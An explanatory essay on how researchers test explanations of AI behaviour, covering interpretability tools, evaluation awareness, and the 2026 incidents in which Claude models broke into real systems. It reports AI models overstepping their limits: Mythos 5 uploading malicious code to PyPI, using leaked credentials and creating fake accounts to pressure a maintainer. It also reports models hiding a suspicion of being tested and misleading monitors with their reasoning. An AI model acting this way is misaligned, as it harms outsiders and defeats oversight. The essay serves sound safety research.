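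The edit changed only the names, and a fall from 87% to 3% is far too large to be chance. Karvonen and colleagues present this only as an attribution claim, meaning a claim about which part of the input mattered. A mechanistic explanation would also have to show where in Gemma the names override the arithmetic.

The agent's written explanations are often convincing, but some are probably wrong or incomplete, so the answer key uses only the measured results. Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

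The gap between 15 and 50 allows for sampling error. With 30 responses to each prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 30 could easily come from a real change of 17 or 43. The false claims also look plausible, because the agent thought each of those edits was worth trying.

### Three tools without uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test interpretability tools. A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim about it, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE. All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in auditing games.

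None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings.

The tools' output sometimes improved the agent's answer, for example by revealing that the model had memorised an association, but at other times it left out the important information or was misleading. The output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the natural-language autoencoder, an AI judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. For Gemma, a description might mention parameter names and a range of numbers, but the agent could already see both in the conversation.

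This also explains how the same tools can succeed on planted traits. A planted trait often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. If a model is writing a chocolate recipe and a tool's output mentions reward models, the auditor has learned something new. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary detail of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. A tool that is good at detecting absent concepts can still be useless for identifying which of fifty ordinary details caused the behaviour.

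The experiment doesn't show whether the causal link is missing from the activations or whether these tools fail to extract it. If it is missing, researchers would need to look at the weights or trace circuits. The agent also had to predict without steering or activation patching, because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment it has to predict. The negative result therefore applies to tools that read activations and is little evidence about methods that change them. We also don't know how good the predictions could have been, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without making the edits.

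Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to answer these questions. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit, and a whole investigation costs one or two dollars. The researchers use the questions as stand-ins for harder ones where no clean edit exists, and they regard failure on the easy ones as a bad sign. That worry is reasonable, but a tool that can't identify which word in a prompt mattered might still detect a suspicion that appears nowhere in the text.

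People often defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts that had been translated into English without their answers. These guesses weaken the case for needing the tool, although the researchers who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have included clues.

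Asking the model is another alternative that takes little effort. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as good at it as Opus 4.8. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned from experiments on the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may therefore have learned the pattern as any observer could, without special access to its own workings. Models were also trained to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weak models make predictions on new cases but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

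### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of a test

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model did extremely well in tests for misbehaviour, with a measured rate of misaligned behaviour of 0% in one set. But it often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. It might have behaved well because it was well aligned or because it had recognised the test, and both explanations predict the same score. Editing the prompts could make the tests more realistic, but nobody could be sure of having removed every clue.

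Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that resembled tests with those on prompts that resembled real use to find a direction for evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This is good evidence that the perfect score depended on the model's internal state during the test. The prompts stayed the same, so easier or harder scenarios can't explain the change. The result also shows that the model could misbehave in these scenarios, which the ordinary tests had not revealed. That is a reason not to treat 0% as the rate of misbehavior in real use.

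The 8% isn't an estimate of that rate either, because steering can make a model worse at following instructions or judging consequences, and some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect of this. Anthropic steered with random directions as a control, but that can't rule out side effects specific to this direction. Prompts that resemble tests may also be more dramatic, suspicious or obviously about ethics than ordinary ones, so the direction may include some of the model's alertness to wrongdoing. Subtracting it would then make the model less careful as well as less likely to suspect a test.

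To separate these possibilities, researchers could build directions from other meaningful contrasts, such as dramatic and undramatic stories, and subtract those at the same strength. They could also extract the evaluation-awareness direction from several unrelated sets of prompts. If the rate rises to around 8% for each set, the choice of prompts probably isn't responsible. If it rises for only one set out of ten, the researchers may have found that one by searching. More directly, they could make the scenarios more realistic without steering the model. If the explanation is right and the new scenarios reduce the model's suspicion, the model should misbehave more often.

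Removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested would not make the tests match ordinary use, even if the direction used to remove it represented nothing else. A test may, for example, give a model an unusually strong reason to blackmail someone, and most users never create such a situation.

Karvonen and colleagues observe that Anthropic mostly hedges when it presents this kind of internal evidence in its reports on Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Without a known answer, it is hard to judge how much weight to give the evidence.

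### Internal evidence about the 2026 cyber incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first said the models believed the real internet was part of the simulation, citing written reasoning in which they repeatedly called it a simulation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation. The company now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

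In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the code. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

If an honest mistake about the simulation had caused this, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped the model. Anthropic tested that prediction by going back to points in the transcript, editing what the model had just seen and letting it continue. When the edit added signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox, the area set aside for the exercise, stayed at about 45%.

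When the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model stopped trying to upload the code by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. So the model wasn't completely indifferent to whether its targets were real, and an explanation based on indifference alone would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

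Two other experiments support the view that the reasoning was biased. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence without the earlier conversation, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The model could recognise the evidence and follow the rule, but it did both less often in the middle of the task.

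All of these experiments changed or compared text. Anthropic also examined the model's activations with natural-language autoencoders and a template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

| Internal evidence about Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" when the model wrote that the environment was simulated | 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text |
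| Descriptions of the environment as real when the model's reasoning called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| Repeated descriptions of rationalisation when the model answered that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

These results fit the claim that the model had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The first difference is small. To interpret the second, we would need to know how often the autoencoder describes things as real when the environment is a simulation. The word "real" can also mean something else. In one description, of a real Stripe payment page having loaded, it might only mean that the page works.

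Anthropic acknowledges that the third result has an even simpler explanation. When a model writes an argument for continuing, a description like "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text. The output would be the same whether the model had a hidden motive or the tool was only summarising.

A comparison group helped a little with a second model, an unreleased one that had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic asked it whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it wouldn't attack real targets but continued anyway, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation in 10 of them. They showed no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But at a rate of 10 in 210, or about 5%, a comparison group of 15 answers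 would contain no such case about half the time, so the absence of cases is strong evidence only if the group was much larger.

The main evidence for biased reasoning is therefore the experiments with edited text. The internal evidence supports the same conclusion, but it wouldn't have been enough to overturn the July explanation. Anthropic still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them, even though taking written reasoning at face value led to its mistaken first explanation.

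The diagnosis of "biased reasoning" also doesn't explain where the bias came from. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, but it didn't become more common as that stage went on. Adding more alignment exercises to this stage reduced the bias. That may help prevent another incident, but the exercises could have worked without removing the original cause.

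### A second investigation of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

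In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much the model's beliefs about the maintainer mattered. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to this summary suggesting that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

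After about four such additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every observed run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The size of the gap between answers and behavior depended partly on the wording of the question.

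This is strong evidence against using the model's answers to questions to explain the attacks. It doesn't show why the model behaves differently from how it answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but testing this would require training details outside the scope of their work.

They also found that newer Claude models attacked less, but this may be partly because those models were more suspicious that someone was testing their alignment. That suspicion usually led models not to attack, but Mythos 5 justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Thinking that a situation isn't real can therefore make a model behave better or worse, depending on whether it believes it is in a test of its conduct or a game it is supposed to win. This complicates the kind of experiment Anthropic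 ran on Sonnet 4.5, because a steering direction built from realistic and unrealistic prompts could easily combine the two beliefs.

Investigators of another incident had much less to work with. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a 91-page report on the incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in it. METR relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, although it found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. It also couldn't run the main model involved, so it could compare explanations with the existing records but couldn't edit a transcript and see whether that model would act differently.

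### What outside reviewers accepted

Explaining one incident doesn't show whether a model has other serious problems that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive. One of its four arguments relies on the company's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

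In October, three METR researchers examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent it. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

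So METR accepted the conclusion but did not accept that the evidence about alignment was enough to support it. This matters for the next model, because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as capabilities improve. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

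The evidence that investigators rely on most may also be getting worse. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

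One of these properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. An investigator who reads only such a model's written reasoning could miss much of how it reached its answer.

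Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads all of it. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's arguments persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

Simulated tests have a similar problem. In one of UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered 96% of the time that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Almost any good result from that test could be due to the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues had already left GPT-6 Astra out of their experiments on the incident because it recognised simulations too often. These problems are good reasons to develop methods that examine a model's internals, but they aren't evidence that the current methods work.

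### What a report should state

A reader who can't compare an explanation with a known answer needs to see how the explanation could have failed. Suppose the furniture shop notices that its refund model approves many late requests that mention a wedding. A useful report on this could include the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does mentioning a wedding make the model more likely to approve a late request? |
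| Inputs covered | 200 real requests in English, sent 31 to 60 days after delivery |
| Tests run | Adding a sentence about a wedding raised approvals from 4% to 52%. This was one of 12 edits, with 30 responses to each message. |
| Baseline | Adding an equally long sentence about the weather gave 5%. |
| Failed predictions | Changing "wedding" to "funeral" should have brought approvals back to about 4%, but they stayed at 49%. |
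| Not examined | Other languages, requests with photographs, the model's activations and its training data |

The failed prediction is probably the most useful line because it shows the shop that the cause is broader than weddings, perhaps any important family event, which the shop can test next. Otherwise, the shop would conclude that the model's problem is specific to weddings and might add a rule about them. Anthropic's reports also show the value of failed predictions, since the July explanation failed when better evidence of a real target didn't change what Mythos 5 did.

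The baseline has to suit the claim. For an edit, it can be another edit of the same length. For a tool that reads activations, the report should include how well someone does with the conversation alone. In CHIVE, none of the three tools beat that baseline. For a claim about a hidden state, the report should include the tool's results on cases where that state is probably absent. If an autoencoder detects unspoken doubts in 19% of the relevant actions, but also in 18% of actions where the model has no reason to doubt anything, the 19% is very weak evidence of doubt.

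The list of tests should include failed attempts and describe the inputs specifically enough for someone else to tell whether they include a new case. For example, a result from 200 written customer requests doesn't cover a photograph of a damaged sofa.

The last item can change how much we trust the others. Anthropic disclosed that it had studied its fourth incident in less depth than the first three, and that its replays started partway through the transcripts. A model in such a replay may misbehave partly because the earlier text already contains misbehaviour. To find out how much this matters, investigators would have to rerun the whole exercise from the beginning, in an environment that the model might recognise as a simulation.
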